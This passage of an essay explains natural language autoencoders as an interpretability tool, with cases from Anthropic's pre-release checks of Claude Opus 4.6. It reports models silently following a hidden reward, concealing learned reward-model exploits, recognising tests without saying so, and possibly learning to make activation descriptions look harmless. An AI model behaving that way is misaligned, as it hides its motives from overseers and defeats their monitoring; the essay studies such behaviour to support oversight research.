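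It is rather like one person describing a picture over the telephone while another tries to draw it. The better the drawing, the more the description must have conveyed. The researchers score the result with this formula:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructor did no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a score of 1 means it rebuilt every activation perfectly. Both language models begin as copies of the model under investigation and would at first produce nonsense, so the researchers start by training them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a model might attend to in a text. This initial training gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

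A high score doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could have developed a private code in which words did not have their usual meanings. To check this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

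### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, and in one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

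In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A separate method, which traces the influence of features found by sparse autoencoders, supported this explanation.

Evaluation awareness was harder to confirm, because nobody can check directly what a model has recognised. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one description of its activations referred to the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

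The researchers then looked for such signs in 16 evaluations. They took 50 random points from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any point referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

The 5% threshold came from ordinary use of Anthropic's programming agent, where the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The threshold is rough because, when a single description is enough to flag a transcript, a false alarm on one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. But the measure changed as expected in other experiments. It rose when the researchers adjusted the model's activations towards those associated with testing, and fell when they adjusted them the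 other way. It also fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried when they rewrote test questions to look more natural, for instance by turning an exam question into a message from a chemist.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that the measure is calibrated. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it in writing, partly because it sampled only 50 points from a response with thousands of words. Describing every point in a long transcript would be too expensive. An overseer who finds no sign of awareness therefore can't assume that the model thought the situation was real.

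### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also tested whether natural language autoencoders would help with a complete investigation. An AI agent had to discover why a small Claude model behaved strangely. Other researchers had trained the Claude model to exploit errors in a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. The Claude model's training material included an invented Oxford study of 52 such errors. It had learned to act on 47 of them, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

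Agents with the autoencoder could find the cause without the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found a description that linked the chocolate to known errors in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what the habits had in common.

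Agents that used the autoencoder did not, however, find significantly more of the strange habits. When agents could search just the early part of the training data, which contained the invented study, they usually found the study without looking inside the model, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage.

The investigation was also easier than a real one. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. Versions trained on a later layer revealed some of the habits but not the reward-model errors that explained them. Someone investigating an ordinary model would not know which layer to choose.

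### Reading individual neurons instead

Other researchers examine a network's neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which supports Cammarata's argument that most neurons have one main function. In the earlier *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons can be at least as good a starting point as sparse autoencoders for tracing how a model produces an output, and they built a method for doing so.

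These methods are closer to mechanistic understanding because researchers can measure how active a neuron was, test what happens when they change it, and begin to work out how the model reached its answer. A natural language autoencoder describes only what an activation contains at one point. It cannot show how the model computed the activation or which part of it led to a particular phrase in the description.

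On the other hand, people can read the descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method directly, without first working out what thousands of neurons do together. The researchers compared their method with sparse autoencoders but not with neurons, so their benchmark does not show whether the method or neurons would be better at finding a hidden motive. Researchers could also use neurons to check the descriptions, as they used sparse autoencoders to check the explanation for the answer 491.

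### Tools with a track record of their own

Detecting evaluation awareness can require evidence from inside a system, but overseers can obtain that evidence without understanding how the system works. Behavioural tests could not show whether Opus 4.6 had recognised a test that it didn't mention, but evidence from inside the model could. The people who obtained this evidence did not understand the model's computation. They relied on a verbaliser, which is itself a large neural network whose workings nobody fully understands.

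They trust it because it has worked on cases where they knew the answer, such as one in which other researchers had planted a hidden motive. A computational reliabilist would give the same kind of justification for trusting a bleed detector, and both justifications have the same weaknesses.

The verbaliser often invents details. For example, it described a text about Korean history as citing a historical source that the text did not mention. Its claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than its specific claims, and a claim that recurs at several nearby points is more likely to be true. The researchers found these patterns by comparing descriptions with the text that the model was reading. They could not use this method to check claims about what the model had recognised, so anyone who applies the patterns to those claims is assuming that they still hold.

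An experiment on rewards gives some reason to do so. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but added a note that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The descriptions had therefore captured something that influenced its behaviour, although small changes to the set-up could make the original effect disappear.

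White-box evidence can be valuable even if people trust it for the same reasons they trust any other tool, because a dangerous model would have to pass two different kinds of check. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden harmful tendency. If 90% of the harmful models and all the harmless ones pass the behavioural tests, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden harmful tendency only from 10% to 9.1%. Suppose a second check, of the model's activations, misses half of the harmful models and raises no false alarms. If the two checks fail independently, passing both lowers the chance to 4.8%.

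The second check helps much less if the models that pass the tests are also the hardest to read. If it missed 90% of them, the chance would fall only to 8.3%. One reason to expect the checks to be fairly independent is that training rewards the verbaliser for conveying what is in an activation, not for making the model look good. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether it could reveal anything the model cannot put into words.

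A model is unlikely to pass both checks by accident, but training could teach it to. If developers penalised a model during training whenever a description of its activations looked suspicious, the model might learn to make those descriptions look harmless without behaving any better, much as Google's model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts.
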